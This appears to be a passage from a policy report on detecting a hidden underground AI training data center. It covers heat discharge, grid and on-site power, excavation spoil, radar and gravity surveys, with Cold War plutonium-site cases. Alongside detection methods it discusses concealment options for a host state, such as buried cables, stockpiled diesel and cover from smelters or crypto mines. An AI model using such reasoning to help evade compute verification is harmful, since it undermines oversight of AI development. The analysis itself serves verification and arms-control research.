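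If the Yenisei carries about 3,000 cubic meters a second there, 6,000 MW would warm it by just under half a degree after full mixing. But the cooling water mixed slowly, and a 1990 survey found that its radioactive contamination stayed stronger on the right side of the river for 250 km, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *A Letter From Krasnoyarsk* (Rush, 2023) repeats the account of a teacher from a village across from the outfall, who said that the warmth made the spot attractive for swimming and fishing, although the authorities forbade both.

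US intelligence knew about the site before there was any reactor heat to detect. Lowenhaupt describes the evidence in *Mission to Birch Woods*. In early 1951 a defector reported that trainloads of mining equipment had gone to the area from East Germany, and he thought the site was a uranium mine. By 1952 the official Soviet list of administrative centers no longer included the local ones. A German prisoner of war who had returned home after several years of construction work at the site passed on hearsay about many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels. Early in 1957 a camera balloon that had drifted across the Soviet Union came down in the Aleutian Islands with photographs of a new city and what looked like a vast mine. That August the CIA sent a U-2 to take better pictures, but cloud covered the target.

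Another informant, who was there in the middle of 1957, said the plant was "entirely underground" and that a "tremendous heat" rose from the elevator shaft all day, according to a CIA report that Burr (2018) published in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*. The heat must have come from something other than a reactor, because the first reactor didn't start until August 25, 1958. Some people at the site were nonetheless convinced that it was an atomic installation, and the guards had strict orders not to speculate about it.

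US intelligence took longer to establish what the plant did. According to NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), US analysts named only Kyshtym and Tomsk as plutonium sites in an estimate with figures for mid-1961, and judged the evidence for any others insufficient. By then the first Krasnoyarsk reactor had been running for almost three years. Bukharin writes that by 1965 US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced material for bombs, so it identified Krasnoyarsk between three and seven years after start-up. The US National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), which calls the site by the name of a nearby village, maps its heating plants and the steam pipes running to the tunnel entrances. Details of the interior stayed unclear for decades. In 1991 the Federation of American Scientists still described the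 three reactors as probably heavy-water types, but they used graphite.

So the host did not hide the site's existence or location for long, but the site's purpose stayed uncertain for years. In Lowenhaupt's account, defectors, prisoners and cameras supplied the evidence, and the warm river played no part. That is weak evidence about whether heat would reveal a site today, because satellites in the early 1960s could not measure a strip of warm water along a riverbank. Judging by the Korean plume, modern satellites probably could have found the outfall of a 6,000 MW site.

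They would have much more trouble with the example site if it were in the same place. Its heat would warm the whole Yenisei by less than a hundredth of a degree, and its cooling water would not carry the radioactive elements that scientists traced for more than 800 km below Krasnoyarsk-26. A lack of winter ice would also be a poor clue, because since the early 1970s a hydroelectric dam upstream of the city of Krasnoyarsk has released water warm enough to keep that part of the river open.

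### Heat with another explanation

The Yenisei dam is one innocent explanation for warm water, and power stations, factories and towns supply others.

A coal-fired power station that sends out 500 MW of electricity at 40 percent efficiency burns fuel at a rate of 1,250 MW and releases the other 750 MW as heat. A neighboring data center that added 100 MW of heat to the same river or cooling towers would raise the total by 13 percent, and the station's own output may vary by more than that between a working day and a holiday. Even a perfect satellite measurement of the combined heat would not separate the two sources. To separate them, a verifier would need the station's fuel and electricity records, and would look for heat that stayed high when the generators were running low.

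A factory could also explain the heat, since steelworks, smelters and chemical plants give off this much. But they also take in ore or feedstock and ship out products. If a plant's outfall stays equally warm through a slump in orders, an analyst has reason to ask what else is running there. Some industries never stop their furnaces, so steady heat alone is not enough to accuse anyone.

District heating, in which one plant pipes hot water to a whole town, can hide the heat completely because it leaves through thousands of radiators and walls. The third reactor at Krasnoyarsk-26, which started up in 1964, also heated the closed city. Von Hippel and Bunn explain in *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors* that this made it so hard to close. It and two reactors at Tomsk kept operating after the Cold War mainly because a quarter of a million people depended on them for winter heat.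 Even the equipment that turned the Krasnoyarsk reactor's heat into steam and hot water was underground, and crews now have to dismantle it, according to World Nuclear News in *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor*.

From above, that arrangement looked like ordinary municipal plumbing. In 1970, American photo-interpreters recorded a heating plant from 1962 or 1963 with steam pipes leading to the utility tunnels of the underground area. Photographs don't show which way the heat is flowing. The pipes may have warmed the tunnels at first and carried reactor heat to the town later.

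A data center would fit into such a system less well than a reactor. Its cooling water usually leaves at 30 to 50°C, too cool for most older heating networks, so the operator would need heat pumps, which use more electricity. Demand also falls in summer, while the computers produce as much heat as before. A town that can use 100 MW in January may need only 10 MW in July, when homes need heat only for tap water. The operator would have to release the other 90 MW into a river or through cooling towers, so a verifier should look for these in summer. The town's heating accounts can also help, since a network that delivers much more heat than its boilers' fuel could supply must have another source.

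Lefdal and Krasnoyarsk-26 leave little doubt that engineers can remove 100 MW of heat from inside a mountain if there is enough cold water beside it. Doing so without leaving a trace that others can attribute to the site is much harder, and how hard depends mostly on the surroundings. On an empty hillside, a shaft that blows warm air all winter has no obvious innocent explanation, and a sharp thermal image of it would be enough to justify asking the host about it. Beside a large river or a fast-moving sea, the heat may be too diluted for a satellite to detect. Next to a power station, the heat may be easy to measure, but it may be impossible to tell whether it comes from the site or the station.

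## Getting power in

The example site needs 100 MW of electricity around the clock. An average American household uses about 1.2 kW (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*), so the site uses about as much as 83,000 households. The operator can draw the electricity from the grid or generate it on site. Parshall also shows that a utility's measurements can reveal much smaller clusters, but only if a verifier can obtain those records and trust them.

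### What 100 MW needs from the grid

The voltage of the supply line matters because the wires lose energy in proportion to the square of the current. For the three-wire alternating current that grids use,

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

Utilities connect a 100 MW site to the high-voltage transmission network because neighborhood lines would lose too much energy and carry too little power. Delivering 100 MW takes about 250 amperes at 230 kilovolts (kV), but 4,600 amperes at 12.47 kV, a common voltage for neighborhood lines in the United States. At the higher current, the same wires would lose 340 times as much energy. A neighborhood line typically carries about 6 MW, so the site would need about 17 of them.

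A plan from Dominion (2025), the main electricity company in Virginia, includes a data center with a projected load of 100 MW in both summer and winter. For $19 million, Dominion will build it a substation with six circuit breakers and a 230 kV line from another planned substation. A second data center, in Stafford County, should reach 136 MW by 2029, and the two nearest substations lack the capacity to supply it. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) allows Dominion to build 2.5 miles of overhead line to it, mostly on steel poles, along a new strip of land 100 feet wide. Including the substation, the work will cost about $50.5 million. Dominion applied in September 2024 and has until July 2027 to bring the line into service. If the whole strip were forested, the builders would have to clear about 12 hectares, leaving a gap that any commercial imaging satellite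 could photograph.

The Stafford line can carry 1,573 megavolt-amperes, which is roughly 1,573 MW and more than eleven times the expected load. An overhead line therefore gives an analyst only an upper limit on a site's power use. Transformers, which reduce the voltage for the equipment inside, usually give a tighter limit because they are expensive and few owners buy several times the capacity they need. Large ones can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so delivering them requires special trailers and strong roads.

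Ordinary data centers also have diesel generators in case the grid fails. The example site would need 40 generators of 2.5 MW each to cover its full load, with exhaust pipes and fuel tanks. But a training cluster can do without most of them. Its operators save the state of the model at intervals, so in a power cut they lose only the work since the last save. A few generators for pumps and lighting would be enough, so the absence of rows of generators doesn't rule out a training cluster.

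### Putting the connection underground

A buried cable can replace the overhead line, but in Britain it costs on average 4.5 times as much over its lifetime, according to *A comparison of electricity transmission technologies*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). The difference in construction cost is larger. The Engineer's *IET report weighs up grid transmission costs* puts 15 km of overhead line that can carry 5,000 MW at nearly £40 million and the equivalent cable at around £330 million. Laying cable in a newly built tunnel costs about two and a half times more again, according to SSEN Transmission's *The right technology at the right price*.

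The line work in Stafford County accounts for $34.1 million of the total. Multiplying that by the British ratio of construction costs gives about $280 million for a buried connection, less than a tenth of the example cluster's roughly $3 billion cost. This estimate is probably too high, since a 5,000 MW link needs many cables side by side and a 100 MW link needs only one set. The cost would not stop a state that was willing to build the cluster, but supply might delay the connection, because almost all the manufacturers consulted for Mott MacDonald's *A Comparison of Electricity Transmission Technologies* (2025) reported full order books.

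Substations can go underground too. Singapore has put a 230 kV substation about the size of four football fields beneath a 34-story office tower. EMA's *Beneath the City* (2025), an article by the country's energy regulator, describes how the builders lowered a 180-tonne transformer into place and installed water cooling because the transformers could overheat. Construction began in early 2019 and employed nearly 2,000 people at its peak. *Going underground*, by the manufacturer ABB, advertises substations that are 98 percent below ground, with only access points and cooling ducts visible.

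Burying the connection removes the pylons and the switchyard, but the cable still has to join the grid somewhere. An analyst can look for new equipment at an existing substation or a place where an overhead line connects to a buried cable. Digging the trench also exposes a strip of soil, and the owner has to keep deep-rooted trees off it afterward. These traces are smaller if the site is close to a substation. Dominion expects to spend only $0.5 million on lines for a data center of more than 200 MW because the new substation will stand next to an existing one.

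### Burning fuel on the site

Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly straightforward way to defeat power monitoring. It could also become too common to arouse suspicion, since the US Army, for one, wants developers on its bases to bring their own power. But a site that burns fuel has to bring in much more energy than its computers use. At 40 percent efficiency, gas turbines need

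100 MW ÷ 0.40 = 250 MW of fuel

and turn the other 150 MW directly into heat, so the site has to release 250 MW of heat in all.

Over a day, 250 MW adds up to 21.6 trillion joules. Natural gas contains about 50 million joules per kilogram and diesel about 43 million, so the site would burn roughly 430 tonnes of gas or 500 tonnes of diesel a day. Adding a steam turbine that runs on the hot exhaust can raise the efficiency to about 60 percent and cut gas use to 290 tonnes a day, but the steam turbine needs its own cooling system.

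Gas is the easier fuel to hide. A pipe about 13 centimeters across could carry 430 tonnes a day at 50 times atmospheric pressure and 10 meters a second. Once grass has grown over the trench, the most visible parts may be the valves and the connection to a larger pipeline. But few remote mountains have a gas main nearby, and a new branch to a place with no town or factory would need an explanation.

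Running the example site on diesel would take about 18 road tankers a day, or one every 80 minutes. A host could also stockpile the fuel before starting. To exceed the loosest proposed cap on a training run, the site would have to run for 117 days and burn about 59,000 tonnes of diesel, which would fill a 70,000-cubic-meter cavern and take about 2,100 tanker trips to deliver. Two or three tankers would carry enough fuel to exceed the strictest cap.

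The turbines also need air. If exhaust 500 K hotter than the outside air carried away the 150 MW of waste heat, it would flow at about 270 kilograms a second, and the intake would need roughly 230 cubic meters of air a second. That is slightly less than the fans at Krasnoyarsk-26 could move, so a tunnel could supply it. An exhaust stack at several hundred degrees would stand out in a thermal image far more than a vent 15 K warmer than the hillside. The operator could cool the exhaust with water, but the water would then need an outlet. Burning gas would also produce about 1,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day.

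### Hydropower and reactors inside rock

Hydropower needs no fuel deliveries and produces no exhaust. Engineers have often put hydroelectric stations inside mountains, where water can drop steeply through rock. Norway has about 200 underground stations. Quebec's Robert-Bourassa station, about 140 meters below the surface, can generate more than 5,600 MW. In Wales, the Dinorwig station occupies caverns inside the mountain Elidir Fawr and can produce about 1,700 MW. It stores energy by pumping water uphill when electricity is cheap, so it could not run a cluster continuously by itself. But its 400 kV cables run underground for about 10 km to protect the scenery, which shows that a mountain site can have a very large power connection without pylons.

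The water that a hydroelectric station needs depends on how far it falls:

flow = power ÷ (density × gravity × height × efficiency)

A hydroelectric station with a drop of 300 meters and an efficiency of 90 percent needs about 38 cubic meters of water a second to generate 100 MW. The same water could carry off the computers' heat and warm by only 0.6 K. A station with that flow usually has a reservoir or a river intake, and it must discharge the water lower down. If it supplied only a cluster in the next cavern, it would need no outgoing power line. An analyst who found a working dam without one would have good reason to ask where the electricity went.

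A reactor could run for months without a fuel delivery. It would produce 300 MW of heat to supply 100 MW of electricity at an efficiency of one-third, and a typical power reactor of that output uses only about 2.4 tonnes of fresh uranium fuel a year. France operated a reactor of about 300 MW electric in a cavern at Chooz, near the Belgian border, from 1967 to 1991. A smaller one in rock at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, supplied about 10 MW of electricity and heated a suburb from 1964 to 1974. Russia's floating power station at Pevek has two 35 MW reactors based on icebreaker designs, and three such reactors would be enough for the example site.

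A reactor solves the fuel problem but triples the heat the site must get rid of. It also attracts the attention of people who already search for secret reactors. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must put its nuclear material under international safeguards, so hiding a reactor would probably break a second agreement. Those safeguards do not cover everything in the United States, Russia or China, and a military reactor there could be an accepted part of a closed site.

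### When another user explains the supply

A hidden cluster may not need a new power supply. A large factory, mine or dam already has power lines and substations, and the cluster could use part of their capacity. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and sites disguised as industrial facilities more likely ways to evade an agreement than data centers on the seabed.

Parshall assumes that a hidden load would attract notice if it exceeded a fifth of its host's average power use. The example site would then need a host that averages 500 MW. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States average even 150 MW, among them refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and semiconductor plants. About half of those sites generate their own power. But the one-fifth limit suits a verifier who can read the host's meter. Someone who has only photographs might miss a cluster that used half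 of a factory's power, since the wires look the same at any load.

An aluminum smelter provides good cover because it uses a lot of electricity day and night. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so diverting 100 MW would cut the smelter's output by about 62,000 tonnes a year. Buyers, or analysts who count shipments of ore and metal, could notice a loss of that size. The owner could avoid the loss by generating more power, but then the plant's fuel use or emissions would rise. Parshall likewise says that when factories with their own power stations divert electricity, the change shows up in their output, power exports or emissions.

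Cryptocurrency mines are a better disguise because they also consist of computers running around the clock and have no physical product to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. An agreement would probably have to require their owners to declare them too.

Ordinary activity at a military base or an old mine would explain much less power use. The homes and offices on a base would have to use as much power as 83,000 households to account for 100 MW. A working mine that crushes ore may use that much, but an abandoned one needs power only for pumps, fans and lights.

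An analyst may find no usable evidence of a data center hidden at a large dam. Heavy electrical equipment is normal there, and the data center could take power directly from the generators without a new power line outside. At a station that produces 1,000 MW, diverting 100 MW would reduce the supply to the grid by less than many seasonal changes in river flow do. An analyst who knew the height of the dam and the flow through the turbines could calculate the station's output, but would still need to know how much of that power left the site over transmission lines.

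### Inferring a site's purpose from its power supply

American intelligence used this kind of reasoning on the Soviet Union with surprising success. In 1958 Charles Reeves, a former Boston power dispatcher working for the CIA, examined a magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals electricity grid. Soviet censors had covered the names on the room's wall diagram. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* recounts how Reeves recognized a hydroelectric station from the pattern of its lines, then worked outward from it using more than 100 Soviet publications, prisoners' reports and balloon photographs of gaps in the forest. Three atomic sites showed up as large substations "not needed to serve cities."

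By April 1959 Reeves had estimated that a uranium enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. U-2 photographs taken that July showed the estimate was only about 10 percent too high. Reeves estimated 150 MW for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, plus or minus 30 percent. A third complex, near Nizhnyaya Tura, seemed to use up to 100 MW, but its power supply did not reveal its purpose. It turned out to be a factory and store for nuclear weapons.

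Power lines can also help analysts decide where to look. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) noted that plotting the lines suggested areas for further study. The method would work less well if the host buried the last few kilometers of line, and Reeves's best result came from a plant that used ten times as much power as the example site.

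A missing power connection can also help show what a building is for. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that US officials identified as a nearly finished reactor. At the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), they said that it had no power lines or switching equipment, so it was not meant to generate electricity. It also lacked the fuel storage and turbines of an oil-fired power station. But the officials said they could not see from above any massive electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system that would have identified it as a reactor. They became certain only after obtaining photographs taken inside.

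An underground data center would need a large power supply even if its owner described it as something else. At an old mine with a declared load of 9 MW, a 230 kV connection and transformers for more than 100 MW would look oversized, because two neighborhood lines could carry that load. The mismatch would justify an inspection but would not prove that the host was cheating, because the Stafford County line also has many times the capacity its customer needs.

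## Excavation and construction

A host that starts with solid rock has to dig halls for the computers and their power and cooling equipment. At the example site, the excavation would be about the size of one large sports hall. Whether the digging exposes the site depends mostly on whether the host has another plausible reason to dig there.

### How much rock has to come out

The computers stand in racks, which are cabinets about as tall as a person. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, 100 MW can run about 770 of them. At 5 square meters each, including a share of the aisles, the racks need 3,850 square meters of floor. Pumps, heat exchangers, transformers and corridors need much more, and multiplying by four to allow for them gives about 15,400 square meters. With a height of 6 meters, the volume is

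15,400 × 6 ≈ 92,000 cubic meters of rock

Broken rock takes up about 1.5 times as much room as it did in the ground because of the gaps between the pieces. The host would have to get rid of about 140,000 cubic meters of spoil, or more than 11,000 truckloads of 12 cubic meters each.

The rack power is about right for recent equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* puts racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, at up to about 120 kilowatts. The factor of four is much less certain. It implies 154 square meters per megawatt, while Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio is 200, which would raise the volume to 120,000 cubic meters. A 700-meter entrance tunnel with a cross-section of 50 square meters would add 35,000. But the calculation also assumes that all 100 MW goes to the racks, although only 71 to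 83 MW would reach the computers. These errors partly cancel, and the true figure is probably around 100,000 cubic meters.

Newer racks fit more power into the same floor area. Supermicro, a server manufacturer, allows for 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, and Nvidia designed those racks to the same footprint as the previous generation. The densest rack announced for 2027, Nvidia's Kyber, will draw about 600 kilowatts, according to Data Center Dynamics. In July 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis said Kyber had been delayed to 2028 because of trouble with a large circuit board inside the rack (James 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied that the schedule had changed (Li 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*).

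The table repeats the calculation for each kind of rack, and for a rack holding four of the older H100 servers. The fourth column keeps the factor of four. The last column instead keeps the area of the plant rooms and corridors at 11,550 square meters, whatever the number of racks.

| Rack | Power per rack | Racks for 100 MW | Rock, if plant rooms scale with the racks | Rock, if plant rooms stay the same |
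|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100 servers | 41 kW | 2,450 | 294,000 m³ | 143,000 m³ |
| Base case | 130 kW | 770 | 92,000 m³ | 92,000 m³ |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 440 | 53,000 m³ | 83,000 m³ |
| Kyber | 600 kW | 167 | 20,000 m³ | 74,000 m³ |

The last column is more realistic, because engineers size transformers and heat exchangers for the megawatts they handle. On that basis, Kyber reduces the digging by about 20 percent, compared with nearly 80 percent if estimated from the rack count. The saving would be a little smaller still, because each Kyber rack also needs a second cabinet beside it, which Data Center Dynamics calls a sidecar.

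Denser racks require less excavation, but the site still draws 100 MW and so produces the same amount of heat. An analyst who estimated computing power only from the size of the spoil heap would therefore underestimate a site with the newest equipment.

### Caverns of similar size

Norway's Olympic ice hockey hall at Gjøvik, built inside a hill, is 61 meters wide, 91 meters long and 25 meters high, and seats 5,300 spectators. According to Multiconsult, an engineering company that worked on it, the builders removed 140,000 cubic meters of solid rock, half as much again as the example site needs, and finished the blasting and roof supports in nine months. A data center would be easier to build in one respect, because it could use a row of halls 10 or 15 meters wide, and narrow roofs are much simpler to hold up than a 61-meter span.

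The Hong Kong Development Bureau (2017) calls cavern construction an established technology and cites a swimming hall in Finland and a wine store in France as examples. Site R, an American military command bunker in Raven Mountain, Pennsylvania, had more than 18,000 square meters of floor on three levels by the early 1950s, according to Haneberg's *Underground Facilities, Geologic and Structural Considerations in the Construction*.

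Haneberg writes that a fault across the ceiling at Cheyenne Mountain delayed work there by more than a year. Engineers try to avoid such delays by drilling out rock cores before tunneling and measuring how much of each core comes up in unbroken pieces longer than 10 centimeters. Drilling rigs and access tracks may therefore appear on a hillside before any tunnel does, although copper exploration would leave the same marks.

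### What a tunneling site looks like from above

An analyst can look for the tunnel entrance, or portal, and for what the crew needs outside it. Loaded trucks need a solid road, and machines need a level yard. A batching plant, which mixes concrete for the tunnel lining, has tall silos with heaps of sand and gravel beside them. If the nearest town is far away, the site will also have rows of worker housing. If the digging took nine months, as at Gjøvik, about 42 loaded trucks would leave the example site every day.

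The spoil heap is especially useful because an analyst can measure it. A heap of 140,000 cubic meters, piled 10 meters deep, would cover 1.4 hectares, or about two soccer fields. Even the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 meters wide, would show it as about 140 pixels.

38 North, a website that analyzes satellite images of North Korea, has used this method at the Punggye-ri nuclear test site. Its article *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2014) put one heap at about 2,000 cubic meters in December 2013, the volume of a tunnel 500 meters long, 2 meters wide and 2 meters high. The heap's area then seemed to double within weeks, which implied another 500 meters of tunnel. The article warned that analysts can only guess at a heap's depth. Its conversion also ignores the fact that rock takes up more space once broken. If the volume grew by a factor of 1.5,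 the first heap would represent about 330 meters of tunnel. Errors of that size matter less for the example site because its spoil would be 70 times as large. An analyst could be wrong by half and still know that somebody had dug out a very large space.

Repeated images help more than a single good one. 38 North (2017) tracked the growth of a teardrop-shaped heap, about 100 meters long and 40 meters wide, using a small shack nearby as a fixed reference point. 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2018) describes repeated images from December 2017 of workers and a growing heap at another portal, along with mining carts that showed the digging was current.

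Builders can also remove spoil heaps by spreading the material on roads. By 2022 workers at Punggye-ri were spreading spoil over the access roads, probably to strengthen them, and 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022) said that this made the amount of digging harder to assess. The example site's spoil would cover 28 kilometers of road 10 meters wide in a layer half a meter deep, but a new road of that length in empty country would itself raise suspicion.

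A former US intelligence analyst has said that he could not work out where the Soviet Union put the rock from its tunnels, because satellite photographs showed so little of it. The Space Review's *Out of sight but not out of mind* reports the remark without naming him or the sites. His recollection is of Cold War satellites, which photographed any one place far less often than commercial satellites do now, but it is still evidence against the idea that a large excavation always leaves a large heap of rock. The same article notes that satellites can show the start of a tunnel but seldom which way it turns after the entrance.

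### Data centers built in the open

Analysts have had more practice monitoring data centers on the surface. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows one at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its planned size, 20 halls of 5 MW each, happens to match that of the example site. An image from May 2024, five months before the owner, Khazna, announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards. By mid-October, free Sentinel-2 images showed the outline of the site and the start of a road.

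The images showed less progress than Khazna reported. On April 21, 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows large stretches of bare ground where the foundations should have been. The visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to have the data center operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the first phase would end in December 2026.

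The federation divides such a project into stages that an analyst can follow. The builders clear the site, lay out the halls, pour foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, install cooling equipment and substations, and finally start the computers. For a few weeks, the open foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans. A host building inside a mountain would complete the middle stages under rock. An analyst would see the clearing at the start and perhaps some cooling and electrical equipment at the end, but only spoil and traffic in between.

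Analysts could roughly estimate the power supply of Colossus, an older data center near Colossus 2 in Memphis, from its outdoor equipment. The local utility had published a satellite image marking the site of a planned 150 MW substation. A later image showed another substation of about the same size, from which an analyst could infer a second 150 MW, and the utility confirmed this in May 2025. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. Photographs taken from an airplane also showed 35 gas turbines when, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the owner, xAI, had permits for 15.

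In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because a large, flat-roofed hall could be many things. A portal with a big fresh heap beside it is rarer, so analysts might notice a buried site sooner while it was being dug. They would lose that advantage once grass covered the heap.

### Measuring ground movement by radar

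Digging can also make the ground above a tunnel sink, and radar satellites can measure very small movements. The method, called radar interferometry, compares two radar images of the same place taken days or months apart. Each pixel records the phase of the returning wave, which is the point it had reached in its cycle of peaks and troughs. If the ground has moved away from the satellite in the meantime, the wave travels farther and comes back at a different point in the cycle. Because it covers the extra distance twice, out and back,

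movement = (phase change ÷ 360°) × (wavelength ÷ 2)

Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use a wavelength of about 5.6 centimeters, so a quarter of a cycle corresponds to 7 millimeters. The phase repeats after every full cycle, so a movement of 35 millimeters would give the same reading as one of 7. Software resolves this by comparing neighboring pixels to find where whole cycles have been missed. The method also needs the surface to reflect the radar in the same way both times. *Which Site, and When* (2026), a study of Himalayan glacial lakes, explains that analysts judge each pixel's reliability by its coherence, a measure of how closely the two images match. Growing plants and fresh snow reduce coherence.

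Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tunneling-induced Ground Subsidence Revealed by Spaceborne and UAV-borne Synthetic Aperture Radar Interferometry*, tried the method above a new metro line in Shenzhen, China. From 28 Sentinel-1 images taken over 14 months, they found that three points on a street and a hotel roof had sunk by 5 to 9 millimeters. A drone carrying its own radar measured up to 2.7 centimeters of movement in a few minutes. The satellite passed only every 12 days, so it could have missed ground that sank and then rose again when workers pumped in grout. The drone's uneven flight may also have distorted its readings. The main source of error in the satellite measurements was the atmosphere, which delays the radar signal by varying amounts.

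Pumping out groundwater can spread ground movement far beyond the tunnel. When a tunneling machine broke down under Seattle, engineers pumped water out of the ground to reach it. Wnuk, Zhou and Gutierrez (2024), in *Tunneling- and dewatering-induced rapid differential ground rebound and delayed subsidence*, found that 0.4 square kilometers of ground sank between August and December 2014, by more than 2.5 centimeters where it sank most.

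Software can do some of the searching. *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment* (2020) describes neural networks trained on artificial examples of sinking ground and tested on real radar data. One network picked out the line of a tunnel under London, and another found sinking over old coalfields in Yorkshire and Derbyshire. These were well-known cases, so the results give little indication of how many false alarms a search of a whole country would raise.

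All of these tunnels and mines lay under soil or weak rock, and hard rock moves much less. A rough formula for the inward movement of the wall of a round tunnel is

movement = rock pressure × radius × (1 + Poisson's ratio) ÷ stiffness

Digging a tunnel 10 meters across in granite at a depth of 300 meters would move its wall inward by less than 2 millimeters. This assumes a pressure of about 8 million pascals, a rock stiffness of 30 billion pascals, and a Poisson's ratio (how much the rock bulges sideways when squeezed) of about 0.25. The movement shrinks with distance and would be a few hundredths of a millimeter at the surface. Even a row of fifteen such tunnels would probably shift the ground above by less than a millimeter, which is too little for the satellites to detect.

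Radar is more likely to help outside the mountain. Where trucks dump excavated rock, the surface changes and the coherence between successive radar images drops sharply. The heap then keeps settling for months. Radar also works at night and through cloud, which blocks ordinary cameras.

### Old mines, metros and basements

A host with an old mine may not need to dig. The Lefdal mine has nearly eight times the floor area that the example site needs. The host would still have to bring in equipment, but delivering 770 racks at ten per truck would take fewer than 80 trips, compared with 11,000 to remove the spoil from a new excavation. Pumps, pipes and transformers would require more trips, and an analyst might mistake the traffic for a mine reopening. A verifier can list a country's large mines and tunnels in advance and check which have enough power and cooling water nearby. The list would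 probably omit old military tunnels, which are the most important to check.

New digging can also have an innocent explanation. A kilometer of metro line with two tunnels, each 6.5 meters across, produces about 66,000 cubic meters of rock. The example site would produce as much rock as 1.4 kilometers of such a line, or less than 400 meters of the 17.5-meter-wide tunnel in Seattle. If the host were also building 20 kilometers of metro, the halls would add about 7 percent to the spoil. An analyst who can only guess at the depth of the heaps would not notice the difference. The largest open-pit mines move about 250,000 tonnes of rock a day, as much as the example site would produce in total. Dams provide the best explanation, because their builders dig tunnels, pour concrete, bring in heavy electrical equipment and then use much of the broken rock in the dam.

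Near the surface, builders often dig an open pit, build the structure in it and cover it. Haneberg notes that such sites are easy to pinpoint during construction, and that disturbed soil may reveal them afterward. But an open pit in a city looks like the start of any large building. Around 1960, the US government built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, while the hotel was adding a wing above it. The public didn't learn of the bunker until 1992. Oracle's data center in Jerusalem, under a parking garage and an office tower, could have been as inconspicuous if Oracle had not announced it.

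### The people who do the building

Construction workers can tell an intelligence agency where the tunnels lead, how large the halls are and what the engineers plan to put in them, none of which a photograph of the entrance shows. When countries have hired foreign crews to build underground facilities, Western agencies have questioned the workers afterward, and some workers handed over blueprints. The Space Review describes this as a primary and apparently very good source of intelligence on such facilities. After the Cold War, Russians who had worked inside Kosvinsky Mountain, a nuclear command post in the Urals, also moved to the West and offered what they knew.

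A host can avoid the first problem by hiring only its own citizens, which is realistic for any country with a mining industry. It would still need many of them. Singapore's underground substation alone took nearly 2,000 people at its peak. Workers may also talk too late to stop a prohibited training run. The people from Kosvinsky emigrated only after the Cold War ended, and the German prisoner who described the tunnels at Krasnoyarsk-26 did so only after he returned home.

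What workers know about a site depends on their jobs. A miner could give the size of a hall but might believe it was for storing fuel, because the same hall could be used for fuel or a data center. The electricians and pipefitters who come later would see 100 MW of transformers and cooling pipes leading to hundreds of racks, so they would have a much better idea of its purpose. A host that reuses an old mine needs few miners but still needs electricians and pipefitters.

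## Sensing underground facilities from above and from the ground

Even without informants or photographs of the digging, a verifier can still try instruments that detect the cavern or the machines inside it. Geologists and engineers already use most of these instruments to look for ore, groundwater and forgotten mine shafts. Those that detect missing rock work equally well whether the cavern is empty or full, but those that detect vibration or magnetic fields work only while equipment is running. Nearly all of them must be within about a kilometer of the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

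### Gravity

Gravity is slightly weaker above a cavern, because air has replaced rock. Geophysicists measure the difference in microgal, and one microgal is about a billionth of normal gravity. If the cavern is small compared with its distance from the instrument, they can treat the missing rock as a single point:

change in gravity = G × missing mass ÷ distance²

G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10^-11 in metric units. At 2,650 kilograms per cubic meter, the 92,000 cubic meters of rock dug out of the example site had a mass of about 244 million kilograms. At 100 meters, the change is

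6.67 × 10^-11 × 244,000,000 ÷ 100² ≈ 1.6 × 10^-6 meters per second squared

or about 160 microgal. At 500 meters it is 6.5 microgal, and at 400 km, the height of a low satellite, about a hundred-thousandth of a microgal.

Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) assessed such instruments for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*. They wrote as members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. By their figures, a good gravimeter can resolve about 10 microgal when stationary, and perhaps 1 with great care, but only about 1,000 on a moving vehicle or aircraft. A surveyor 100 meters above the example site could find it, and one 500 meters above it might. The signal at the satellite is a million times too small for an instrument that resolves 10 microgal.

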